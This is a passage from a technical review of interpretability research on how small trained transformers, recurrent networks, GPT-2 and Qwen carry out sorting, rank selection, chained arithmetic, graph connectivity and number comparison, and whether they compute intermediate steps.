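|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | – | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 18, 31, 42 | 18 | 18 |
| 18 | 31, 42 | 31 | 31 |
| 31 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

This is repeated removal, with one removal per forward pass. The network does not need to store which numbers it has used, because it can continue from the last number it wrote. The intermediate results appear in the output.

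In the k-th smallest task, these steps don't appear in the output. A sorting network outputs the third smallest number on its third pass, after the two smaller ones, while GPT-2 has to output it in one pass. To use the same method, GPT-2 would have to remove the smaller numbers in successive layers, and the intermediate numbers would be in the residual stream. During training, the sorting network always receives the correct earlier numbers and learns each step separately, whereas GPT-2 received only lists and final answers.

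Early in training, both heads copy numbers from overlapping ranges. Later they divide the range between them, so that each copies the numbers in its own stretches rather than carrying out a separate step. In McDougall's network, one head handled numbers from about 28 to 37 and the other handled most of the rest. Urdshals and Urdshals found that this division made the solution simpler, according to a measure of how precisely the weights have to be set. The division also appeared without weight decay, a common training method that pushes weights towards zero.

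The spacing between numbers in the training lists affected this division of labour. In ordinary lists, neighbouring numbers in sorted order are 4.7 apart on average. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained a network on lists with an average gap of 2.2, the heads first split the range between them, but the split later disappeared. One head then copied every number, while the other attended to the same numbers and slightly lowered their scores. Replacing the second head's output with its average did not change accuracy but made the network slightly less confident in its answers.

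GPT-2's heads could divide up numbers in a similar way. If so, some of the size heads that Hou and colleagues removed might have handled part of the number range rather than a step in the reasoning tree.

The network can give the right answer while attending more to the wrong number, so predicting its output from attention alone can lead to mistakes. When three numbers are close together, McDougall's network often attends more to the third than to the second, which should come next. The output-value circuit corrects for this because attending to a number also slightly raises the scores of numbers just below it and lowers the scores of those just above. Attention to either the second or the third number therefore raises the second's score.

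The rule also works less well when the gap to the next number is large. Urdshals and Urdshals divided the possible pairs of current and next numbers into regions. The average loss (the penalty for giving the right answer too little probability) was 0.30 to 0.62 in regions where the next number is far above the current one, and 0.02 to 0.04 elsewhere. Such large jumps make up less than 1 per cent of the training data. "Attend to the next larger number" is therefore a good summary of what the network does on typical lists, but the weights implement the rule less well for gaps that were rare in training.

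### Picking the second-largest number

The closest match to selection by rank is in *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks that the Alignment Research Center published in January 2026. One family of these networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list, which in a list of ten is the ninth smallest.

These are recurrent networks, not transformers. They read one number at a time and update a hidden state, a short vector that is their only memory of the numbers so far. If x_t is the number they read at step t and h_t is the hidden state before they read it, the update is

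$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_h h_t + W_x x_t)$$

The hidden state starts at zero. After the last number, a third matrix turns it into one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. A recurrent network has to work in steps, since earlier numbers can affect the answer only through the hidden state. A transformer can process the whole list at once, so finding intermediate results in a recurrent network is little evidence about whether GPT-2 forms them.

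The smallest network in the family has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right:

$$W_x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_h = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_o = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the numbers are 3 and 5. After the network reads 3, its hidden state is (3, 0), because ReLU turns −3 into 0. After it reads 5, the state is (5 − 3, 0), or (2, 0). The output scores are 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly chooses the position of 3. If 5 comes first, the hidden state ends at (0, 2) and the scores swap. The network stores the first number, subtracts it from the second and uses the sign of the result to choose a position.

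The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but its subtraction is slightly off. The difference between its two output scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two inputs. The coefficients depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, any imbalance between the coefficients favours the right answer. In the other two, they need to be equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails when the two numbers are almost the same, which happens on a share of inputs of about

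$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This agrees closely with the error rate that ARC measured.

The network that has resisted explanation has 432 weights, with 16 neurons in its hidden state and ten numbers to read. It is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out what five of its neurons do, at least approximately:

- Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far.
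- Neuron 7 holds how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far.
- Neuron 6 holds the same shortfall with the previous number left out of the comparison.
- Neuron 1 leaves out the number before that instead.

Here are their idealised values as the network reads 2, 5, 1 and 4.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
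| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is enough to identify 4 as the second-largest number. Neuron 7 is above 0, so 4 is not the largest. Neuron 1, which leaves out the 5, is 0, so no other number is larger than 4. This works because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC calls the maximum with one number left out a leave-one-out maximum. It built a network by hand that uses 22 neurons to compute all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time.

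The trained network's weights show that it computes intermediate results and passes them between neurons. Neurons 2 and 4 keep a running maximum, neurons 6 and 7 read it at the next step, and neuron 1 reads all four. Researchers who study GPT-2 have to establish such facts with probes and swaps.

One reader of ARC's post found that four of the neurons, including 1, 6 and 7, closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This fits the leave-one-out account, because a leave-one-out maximum equals the largest number unless that number is the one omitted, when it equals the second-largest. Another reader found that the network became perfectly accurate when every input except the two largest was set to zero, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by smaller numbers.

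### Estimating accuracy from the weights

ARC does not consider the 432-weight network understood. It requires an explanation of a network to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy, calculated from the weights rather than from trial runs. This estimate should be at least as close to the true accuracy as one obtained with the same amount of computation by sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers.

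Sampling is hard to beat. One run of the 432-weight network takes about 2,900 multiplications. A thousand runs take 2.9 million and typically give its accuracy to within about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.953 \times 0.047}{1000}} \approx 0.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

To compete with sampling, an estimate must be as accurate for the same amount of computation, on average over many similar networks, since a single estimate could be close by luck. An estimate from the weights easily meets this standard for the 10-weight network, because a handful of operations gives the error rate of 1 in 13,000, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

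ARC also has a stricter test called surprise accounting. It counts, in bits, everything an explanation has to check and find true, then adds any remaining surprise at the network's accuracy. A full explanation should need no more bits than training used to select the network. For the 10-weight network, the signs and rough sizes of the weights take 14 bits, the direction of the imbalance in the four safe regions takes 4, and the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions takes 22. The total is 40 bits, which is plausibly about as many as training used.

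The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions to check, which let it roughly match sampling on this network. It considers the network more or less understood.

That method doesn't extend to ten numbers, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The analysis of individual neurons covers only five of the 16. Most of the others have dense connections and no known counterpart in the hand-built network. The errors in the approximate descriptions also grow from neuron to neuron, and ARC has not accounted for their combined effect. It has therefore described part of the network but has no adequate estimate of the 95.3 per cent.

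This standard is stricter than necessary to show that a network works in steps. The running maximum is a real intermediate result even if no one can calculate the accuracy that follows from it. But without that calculation, it is unclear how many of the network's correct answers depend on the running maximum and how many on the 11 unexplained neurons. The same uncertainty would remain for GPT-2 even if some swap experiments succeeded.

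ARC has since made progress on a different problem, estimating the average output of networks with random, untrained weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, an ARC post from May 2026, reports that for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best methods sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. These methods assume that activations follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution and track small departures from it. Training can make much more complicated departures important, so the methods do not carry over to a network that has learned to find the second-largest number. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), lists trained networks as an open problem and suggests that an estimator would probably need information about the training process. ARC then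 launched a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, which is also about random networks.

### Translating a transformer into a short program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a general method for translating small trained transformers into a variant of RASP, a programming language introduced by Weiss and colleagues. The first translation gives every path through the network its own variables and reproduces the network exactly, provided that a simpler, linear operation can replace the network's normalisation steps. This version is usually far too long to read, so the researchers remove every part that has little effect on the output and replace what remains with standard operations where possible. They accept a program if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

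In one study, researchers trained a one-layer and a four-layer transformer to find the most frequent character in a string, then translated each network into a program. The first translations had 56 and 16,201,616 lines, respectively. After pruning, both reduced to the same three-line program, which uses even attention to count the characters and outputs the one with the highest count. The four-layer network had enough layers for several steps but needed only one, so GPT-2's 12 layers are not evidence that it solves the selection task in stages.

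For sorting, the method recovered much the same algorithm that McDougall and the Urdshals pair had found by studying the weights. From the current number, the network attends to larger numbers, most strongly to the smallest of them. An MLP then picks out the number with the most attention and removes the rest. If no larger number remains, attention spreads out, and the MLP turns this into a signal to stop. No standard operation could replace the MLP, so the researchers inferred its role from sample inputs, which makes this part of the explanation less certain.

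Another program, which copies a string with no repeated characters, does use an intermediate result. Suppose the string is d, a, c, b and the network has just written d. An earlier attention step has recorded at each position which character came before it, so the position of a carries the record "d". The next attention step matches the current character, d, to that record and copies a. This second step depends on the first step's record, so ordinary training can produce a stepwise solution in a transformer.

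GPT-2 would probably take longer to analyse, because its 12 layers of 12 heads give 13^12, or about 23 trillion, paths through the attention heads from each starting variable. Huang and colleagues prune in stages to avoid writing out every path, but their networks had at most four layers.

The method also worked best on networks that stayed accurate on inputs longer than those they were trained on. The researchers trained networks on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 51 to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, at least one network handled the longer inputs, and every network that did could be translated. On three other tasks, no network handled the longer inputs, and translation failed. The researchers also tested formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules, such as a rule that brackets must balance. Translation succeeded for 9 of the 14 languages on which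 networks handled longer inputs, and for none of the 3 on which they did not.

Part of this link comes from the test itself, because a program also had to match the network on the longer inputs, where a failing network may behave erratically. When Huang and colleagues required a match only on the training lengths, they could translate some of the networks that had failed. Some other networks still had no short program, even on lengths where they answered correctly.

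## Tests on longer lists, closer numbers and reordered steps

If two networks both sort random lists of 16 numbers perfectly, their results on those lists can't show whether they use different algorithms. Researchers can look for inputs on which different algorithms should give different results, such as longer lists, lists of numbers that are close together, or problems with their steps in a different order.

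These tests have distinguished algorithms that looked identical at the training length, but they are weaker evidence about whether a network works in steps. A network that works in steps can still fail on a longer list, and a network with a second stage sometimes generalises worse than one without it.

### What a high score can hide

Random lists seldom contain the cases that would expose a faulty method. Suppose a GPT-2 trained to find the fourth smallest number (k = 4) can order any two numbers unless they differ by 1, like 117 and 118, in which case it picks an order at random. In a list of 16 different numbers drawn at random from 1 to 512, the chance that the fifth smallest is exactly 1 above the fourth is 16/512, or about 3 per cent, and the chance that the third smallest is exactly 1 below the fourth is the same. The network would therefore pick at random on about 6 per cent of lists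 and get about 3 per cent of all lists wrong.

Hou and colleagues reported an accuracy of 94.9 per cent for k = 4, which is low enough that the network could have this fault. Their networks for k from 5 to 8 could also have it, but those for k = 1, 2 and 3 made too few errors to have it in full. A list of 16 neighbouring numbers, such as 110 to 125 in random order, would show whether a network has the fault, since a network with it would have to guess every time. The list has the usual length and contains only familiar numbers, so unfamiliar input could not explain a failure.

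### Two algorithms with the same perfect score

Gatmiry and colleagues ran tests of this kind on small sorting networks with two layers and one attention head per layer. Each network received 16 different whole numbers in random order and a separator, then wrote the numbers from smallest to largest. One attention layer is enough to find the next larger number at each step, as in the sorting circuit that Urdshals and Urdshals studied, so the task did not require the second layer.

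The networks that learned the task sorted lists of 16 with 100 per cent accuracy. Gatmiry and colleagues then switched off the second attention layer in each one. Some networks still sorted every list, while others sorted almost none, and hardly any fell in between. Gatmiry and colleagues call the networks that work without the layer single-stage and those that need it two-stage. Every network needed its first attention layer. The training data came in the same order each time, so the networks' differences must come from their random starting weights.

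In a single-stage network, the head usually gives the correct next number the most attention, but it also gives some to the numbers just above it. About 3.6 numbers receive a weight above 0.04, and Gatmiry and colleagues call these the candidate set. The network sometimes writes the right number even when a wrong candidate gets the most attention, so they suggest that the MLPs and the output matrix choose among the candidates. In two-stage networks, each head concentrates on about 1.5 numbers.

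On longer lists, the two-stage networks stayed almost perfect, even when the list contained every number in the range. The single-stage networks lost accuracy as the lists grew. None of these networks had a position encoding, the extra signal that tells a transformer where each token stands, so a longer list did not confront them with unfamiliar positions. It did confront them with numbers that lie closer together. If a list holds K different numbers from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in sorted order is

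$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

The table shows what this means for numbers from 1 to 256.

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 | Average number of runs of four consecutive integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.003 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 13% | 0.05 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 0.9 |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 15 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 253 |

At the training length of 16, about 63 per cent of lists contain at least one isolated pair such as 41 and 42, so a single-stage network must be able to handle them. A run of four consecutive numbers appears in only about one list in 380. Suppose the network has just written 40 and the list contains 41, 42, 43 and 44. If the head cannot score these four very differently, it passes on a blend of them, and the MLPs have to recover 41 from a kind of blend that was very rare in training.

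Gatmiry and colleagues confirmed that runs of consecutive integers are a problem even in short lists. Single-stage networks could not sort a shuffled run, while two-stage networks could. Longer lists make the problem worse. On lists eight times the training length, the first head's candidate set grew to 8.7 numbers in single-stage networks but only 3.1 in two-stage networks. Veličković and colleagues proved that attention must spread out on long lists, but some networks can evidently limit the spread up to greater lengths than others.

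Gatmiry and colleagues found that single-stage networks overcame this weakness when trained on longer lists, where runs are less rare. After training on lists of 32, the networks predicted 89 per cent of the numbers correctly on a list of 32 consecutive integers. If the errors were independent, they would sort only about 3 per cent of such lists without a mistake. After training on lists of 64, they got every number right.

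Every network, including the two-stage ones, failed abruptly once the gap to the next number exceeded a certain size. This size was smaller for networks trained on longer lists, where large gaps were rarer. Two-stage networks usually handled larger gaps than single-stage networks did. Two-stage networks trained on lists of fewer than 16 numbers varied a great deal in how well they generalised to longer lists, and none did so perfectly.

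### What the first layer passes to the second

When the next number is exactly 1 higher than the previous one, most two-stage networks predict it correctly without the second of their two attention layers. At larger gaps they need that layer, and the first head increasingly attends to the separator or to numbers the network has already written.

To check this division, Gatmiry and colleagues forced the heads to attend to chosen numbers in 23 two-stage networks, using lists of 32 numbers from 1 to 512. They first redirected the first head but left the second head's input unchanged, so the first could affect the answer only directly. When the correct next number was 1 higher than the one before it, this often made the network write the chosen number, though the success rate varied widely between networks. At a gap of 20, it almost never worked. Redirecting the second head nearly always changed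 the output at the larger gaps. In about 20 per cent of cases with a gap of 1, either intervention would have worked on its own, so both routes can influence the same answer.

At average gaps the layers seem to work together. Without any interference, the first head attends most to the correct next number about 86 per cent of the time, and the second head about 99.5 per cent. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the first layer supplies an upper bound, so the second can search a narrower range.

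This was tested in networks that had just written 250. When the first head was forced to attend to 270, the second head usually attended most to a number between 250 and 270. Raising the forced number also raised the second head's main target, until it levelled off at around 300. When the first head's attention was divided among several numbers, the second head's main target depended mainly on the smallest of them. That suits sorting, since the next number to write is the smallest one above 250.

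The second head gets this information almost entirely from the first MLP. When Gatmiry and colleagues removed everything else from the second head's input, the share of correctly sorted lists fell by at most 0.05 percentage points in 13 of 15 two-stage networks. The remaining two networks also relied on other parts of the residual stream.

The researchers changed what the first layer collected, and the second layer's behaviour changed in the predicted direction. This is much better evidence for an intermediate step than anything available for GPT-2, and together with the experiments that forced the second head, it comes close to a swap test. However, the upper bound does not explain success on the longest lists. The second head no longer stayed within the bound when the forced number was only slightly above the current one, and numbers on very long lists are that close together. On those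 lists, the networks probably rely more on the first layer's ability to handle small gaps.

### What decides which algorithm a network learns

A small change to the starting weights can determine which algorithm a network learns. Gatmiry and colleagues varied the spread of the random starting weights in each layer and trained 100 networks for each setting, on lists of 16 numbers from 1 to 128.

| Spread in layer 1 | Spread in layer 2 | Share of two-stage networks |
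|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

A layer that starts with larger weights probably learns faster at first. If the first layer solves the task early, the second attention layer has little left to learn. In line with this, the second head in single-stage networks almost never attends to the number the network is about to write.

Networks were also more often two-stage when the task was harder. Nearly all were single-stage when the numbers ran from 1 to 64, and most were two-stage when they ran from 1 to 512. When the numbers ran from 1 to 256, every network with 32-coordinate vectors was two-stage, and none with 80-coordinate vectors was. Networks seem to learn to use the second layer when their vectors have too few coordinates for the first layer to tell the numbers apart.

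GPT-2's vectors have 768 coordinates, which on this pattern would favour a single stage. The comparison is loose because GPT-2 was already pretrained when Hou and colleagues began. Pretraining also limits what they could learn from repeating their experiment with other random seeds, since every repeat started from the same weights.

### When the second stage makes things worse

Generalising to longer lists is not a sign of a second stage. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer design to find the minimum of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, which is the selection task for k = 1 except that numbers can repeat. Some networks again needed the second attention layer and others did not, but this time the single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

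Two-stage networks made mistakes when many numbers lay close to the minimum. This crowding becomes common as lists grow, so longer lists hurt their accuracy more. Single-stage networks made fewer of these mistakes but had more trouble with repeated numbers, perhaps because many copies of the second-smallest number can together receive more attention than the minimum. In a third task, making change with the largest possible coin at each step, greater reliance on the second layer tended to accompany better results, but the correlation was weaker than in sorting.

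Even in sorting, networks can generalise to longer lists without a second stage. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, they found a setting in which every network used a single stage and still generalised. One-layer networks also generalised with two heads but not with one, so a second head can replace a second layer. GPT-2 has 12 heads in each layer, so good results on longer lists would be weak evidence of how many stages it uses.

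Adding layers did not produce a clear sequence of steps either. Among networks with four layers and one head per layer, some needed two attention layers, some three and some all four. Every network that used more than one attention layer generalised. A brief inspection of the deeper solutions found no clear sign that different layers handled different gap sizes, and the candidate sets did not shrink from layer to layer. This gives some reason to doubt that a 12-layer model would narrow a list gradually.

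### How this compares with the two steps claimed for GPT-2

The two-stage sorting network resembles the two steps that Hou and colleagues describe in GPT-2. Both start with a broad search and then do a more exact one, but their details are quite different.

| | Two-stage sorting network | Claim about GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate result | A rough upper bound on the next number | The exact set of the k smallest numbers |
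| Next step | Find the smallest number above the last one written | Take the largest member of the set |
| Earlier numbers | Already written in the output | Never written |
| Evidence | Removal of a whole attention layer, forced attention | Attention patterns, removal of selected heads |

A sorting network that has written 7 and 18 only has to find the next number above 18, the largest written so far. It does not need to represent 7 or 18 as a member of the set of the three smallest numbers. The sorting result therefore makes it plausible that transformers narrow their search from one layer to the next, but it does not directly support the reasoning tree.

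The single-stage networks also attend to several candidates and then output one, but the MLPs select it without a second round of attention. A researcher who saw the candidates in the attention pattern could easily mistake this for the tree. Unlike these networks, GPT-2 does attend to the answer in its upper layers, but it may only be copying it.

Researchers could reuse both of the main experiments. They could switch off GPT-2's attention one layer at a time, starting from the top, to see how many layers it needs. They could also force the heads in a lower layer to attend to 63 as well as 7, 18 and 42, and see whether the upper layers then attend to 63.

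### Chained arithmetic in a fixed and a shuffled order

Reordering the numbers in a selection problem does not change the answer. In most reasoning problems, though, each step depends on the one before, and the order in which the steps appear can determine whether a network learns to follow them. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on short chains of addition and subtraction. Each step after the first combines the previous result with a new number, and the network has to give the final value without writing any intermediate steps. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts.

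When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the network correctly solved all problems of up to five steps, the longest in training. It also solved 99 per cent of six-step problems and nearly 90 per cent of seven-step problems.

Lin and colleagues looked for the intermediate results inside this network. In the problem a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, the value of d is 15. They ran the network on a second problem with different numbers and copied some of its internal values into the first run. When the second problem had a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10, d was still 15, and copying values from after the second step had little effect. When it had d = a + 4 instead, d was 9, and copying the same values had a large effect. The network was therefore carrying forward the value of d rather than the separate numbers 4, 6 and 5. When they limited each token's attention to the current step,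 the network lost its ability to solve the problems, but it recovered quickly once attention could reach the end of the previous step.

This is strong evidence of stepwise calculation inside a network of GPT-2's size. However, the fixed order makes the calculation easier, because each step always refers to the variable just before it and the network never has to identify which one to use.

When Lin and colleagues shuffled the order of the steps in training, the network solved only about 40 per cent of five-step problems. Its mistakes were concentrated in problems that subtract a variable from a number. Their example is

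$$m = 16-5,\qquad z = 11-m,\qquad b = z+22$$

Worked step by step, m is 11, z is 0 and b is 22. A network could also try to skip the variables and string the numbers together with the signs in front of them:

$$16-5+11+22 = 44$$

The answer 44 is wrong, even modulo 23, where it becomes 21 instead of 22. The error comes from the second step. That step subtracts m, so the numbers in m must change sign, which gives −16 + 5 + 11 + 22 = 22. If the second step had been z = m − 11, adding and subtracting the numbers in order would have worked, since 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 is also 22.

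The corrected sum shows that a network could compute the answer correctly in parallel, without the intermediate values. For each number, it could count how many later steps subtract the variable that contains it, and reverse the number's sign if the count is odd. The shuffled network appears to have learned a pattern that fails on new data because it leaves out this reversal.

Lin and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a larger network, pretrained weights and more data. The table gives accuracy in per cent on five-step problems with the steps in calculation order. The last row is calculated from how they generated the problems, where each step after the first has a one-in-four chance of subtracting a variable.

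| Steps that subtract a variable | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 24 layers, pretrained | 100 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 5 |
| 24 layers, pretrained, far more problems | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 47 |
| Share of five-step training problems | 32 | 42 | 21 | 5 | 0.4 |

The first row fits the proposed shortcut well. The network nearly always succeeds when no step subtracts a variable, but when two or more steps do, it does no better than random guessing (4 per cent). The pretrained network's results are harder to explain by the shortcut. It gets 97 per cent of problems right when three steps subtract a variable, so it cannot simply be stringing numbers together. Its collapse at four such steps may have more to do with the rarity of those problems, which make up only one in 256 of the five-step training examples. The single-stage sorting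 networks had trouble with runs of consecutive integers for the same reason.

Experiments inside the pretrained network also suggest a mixture of methods. On three-step problems, changing the internal values at a variable's position usually had no effect on the answer, as expected if the network skips the variables. But those values did matter when a step subtracted the variable. The network seems to compute intermediate values only when needed, so Lin and colleagues' conclusion that such networks rely on shortcuts "rather than engaging in true reasoning" is too sweeping.

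They found a similar weakness in large language models from 2024. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell from nearly 100 per cent on three-step problems to about 30 per cent when two steps subtracted a variable and the model had to answer immediately.

Shuffling the steps creates another difficulty because of the causal mask. If z = 11 − m appears before m = 16 − 5, the network can't use the value of m at the position of z and has to combine them later. Tian and colleagues saw this effect in a three-layer network that follows chains of facts. Its attention pattern became disorganised when they reordered the facts in a chain.

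Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, removed this obstacle by letting every position in a logic puzzle attend to every other. They trained 8-layer networks to decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. On puzzles built differently from those in training, the change raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of 8.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of 7.1. Also training the same network to write out its reasoning added 18.9 points. With enough layers, direct answers became nearly as accurate as written-out reasoning, but only for proofs no deeper than those in training. Some failures on reordered problems therefore result from limits on what each position can attend to, not from an inability to combine steps.

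None of this applies directly to the selection task, where Hou and colleagues always shuffled the numbers and GPT-2 still did well. Random order may have helped. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) studies a one-layer transformer that has to copy the token after a special marker. It proves that the network learns to find the marker if the distance between markers varies enough in training. Otherwise, the network learns to look in a fixed place and fails on new inputs. In random lists the k-th smallest number can be anywhere, so a rule based on place would not have helped GPT-2.

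### Which graphs teach an algorithm

A network can also learn a poor rule because its training data is too hard. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict, for every pair of points in a graph, whether a path of links connects them. The training graphs were random and had 20 points. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but they almost never got every pair right when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten points.

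The networks had learned to predict whether two points are connected from how many links each point has. This works well in random graphs, where two points with many links are probably connected. It fails on two separate clusters in which every point has many links, because no path joins the clusters.

A two-layer network is able to do better. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever two points share a link, and also a 1 for each point paired with itself. Attention compares the rows of this table with one another and then collects the rows that match. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analyse, one such layer can compute

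$$A \cdot A^{\top} \cdot A = A^3$$

An entry of A³ is above zero exactly when a path of at most three links joins the two points. A second layer cubes the result and reaches nine links, and L layers reach 3^L. Ye and colleagues prove that this limit is exact for their simplified transformer if none of its weights are negative. Standard two-layer transformers also became unreliable beyond nine links. The two chains of ten points need only nine links, so the networks did not fail for lack of depth.

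The cause was the training data, in which some of the random graphs contained connected points more than nine links apart. A two-layer network cannot find such a path, but it can still reduce its error by predicting "connected" for points with many links, so training on these graphs strengthens that shortcut. Training on graphs within the limit weakens it, because the shortcut produces errors on unconnected parts, while following the links gives the right answer. When Ye and colleagues kept only graphs with paths of up to nine links, the same two-layer design learned to handle the two chains. It also did so when a small share of the graphs had longer paths.

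A one-layer network can handle paths of up to three links, but it failed on longer paths when its training graphs never needed more than two. It did best when some training graphs needed three links and none needed more.

Ye and colleagues also trained deeper networks on the original random graphs, but none of them generalised. This may be because a third layer raises the limit to 27 links, while the shortest path between two points in a 20-point graph is never longer than 19. The deeper network would have no training examples at its limit.

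Selection might work in a similar way, though nobody has tested this. Hou and colleagues trained 12-layer networks on lists of 64 numbers with k up to 32, which is too many numbers to remove at one per layer. Examples that a stepwise method cannot solve in 12 layers could have pushed the networks towards a rule based on the typical size of the k-th smallest number. The comparison is only suggestive, because counting and merging do not need a layer for each removed number.

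### What a failure leaves open

In 2023, many researchers took failure on larger problems as a sign that language models don't reason in steps. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed badly on larger ones. The researchers concluded that transformers match pieces of calculations from their training data instead of learning a general procedure.

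Failure on larger problems does not by itself show that a model isn't working in steps. In another experiment, they trained GPT-3 to write out every step of the calculation, and it was again nearly perfect on familiar sizes and failed on larger ones. This model was writing out steps, so its failure showed only that it had not learned to carry them out beyond the sizes in its training.

A model can also fail on longer inputs because of its size or position encoding. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on inputs of up to 32 items and tested them on up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of network size and position encoding for each task, and different tasks needed different encodings. In one task, the network had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and report what came after it. Only 5 of the 27 combinations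 stayed accurate at every length. An experimenter who tried only one of the other 22 could have concluded that transformers don't learn a general method for the task.

Altabaa and colleagues also found tasks on which training failed. Their networks could not learn to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Even on eight-bit strings, accuracy on the training examples was between 50 and 59 per cent. A transformer can compute the answer in theory, so the problem was with learning, and the result does not show which algorithm the network would use if it had learned the task.

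Chance also affects how well a network handles longer inputs. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) describes networks trained to add numbers of up to 16 digits and to do related tasks with up to 32. Five runs used identical data and differed only in their starting weights. Accuracy was stable up to 16 digits but varied widely from 17 to 32, both between runs and during training. A single network's failure on longer inputs is therefore weak evidence of what the same training usually produces.

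GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position, and Hou and colleagues trained it only on lists of 16 numbers, with the answer always at the same position. If it fails on lists of 24, it may be using a method specific to 16 numbers, or its position encoding may simply cause it to attend to the wrong positions.

The wrong answers would help to tell these apart. Suppose researchers gave the network for k = 3 a list of 24 numbers, all between 257 and 512. A network that narrows to the three smallest should still return the third smallest. A tally built for 16 numbers would return the fourth. A network that picks the number closest to the usual answer, about 90, would return the smallest. If GPT-2 returned the third smallest of only the first 16 numbers, the likely fault would be in how it handles positions, and it might still be working in steps.

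## Number comparison and list selection in pretrained language models

Hou and colleagues trained each GPT-2 model for a single task, using nearly a million lists. Larger language models can name the biggest number in a short list without such training, so they must have learned a method during general training. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced much of that method in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 28-layer model from Alibaba. They found intermediate results that affect later layers, but these record whether a number is the largest so far, not which numbers are the k smallest.

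### How Qwen compares two numbers

The prompt contained one solved example, the maximum of 12 and 4, followed by a new pair. Qwen answered without writing out any steps and got all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers right.

Qwen tokenizes each digit separately, so 60 is two tokens. A number's position here means that of its last digit, where the whole number is first available. For the pair 60 and 10, the computation runs as follows.

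1. By layer 13, the vector at each number's position records its magnitude along a single direction. The amount rises roughly with the logarithm of the number.
2. In layer 14, one attention head copies the magnitude of 60 to the position of 10. This head attends to the first number whatever its value.
3. The position of 10 now holds both magnitudes, along two directions that are nearly at right angles.
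4. MLP neurons in layer 14 compare the magnitudes within limited ranges. Some respond only to numbers of a certain size, others only when the two numbers are close.
5. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local comparisons into one that covers the whole range, and write the result along a single direction.

After step 3, the relevant part of the vector is

$$x = f_1(y_1)\,v_1 + f_2(y_2)\,v_2$$

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ the two directions, and f₁ and f₂ the recorded magnitudes. If both magnitudes were simply base-10 logarithms, 60 and 10 would give the point (1.78, 1), while 3 and 10 would give (0.48, 1). Pairs with a larger first number lie on one side of a diagonal line, and the other pairs lie on the other side. When Hindupur and colleagues moved the point around this plane, Qwen's choice between the two numbers changed roughly where the line predicts.

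Twelve of the 37,888 neurons in the two layers, six in each, do much of the comparing. When the researchers copied in the two magnitudes from another run, holding these twelve neurons at their original values made the answer change much less often.

### Copying a magnitude without its number

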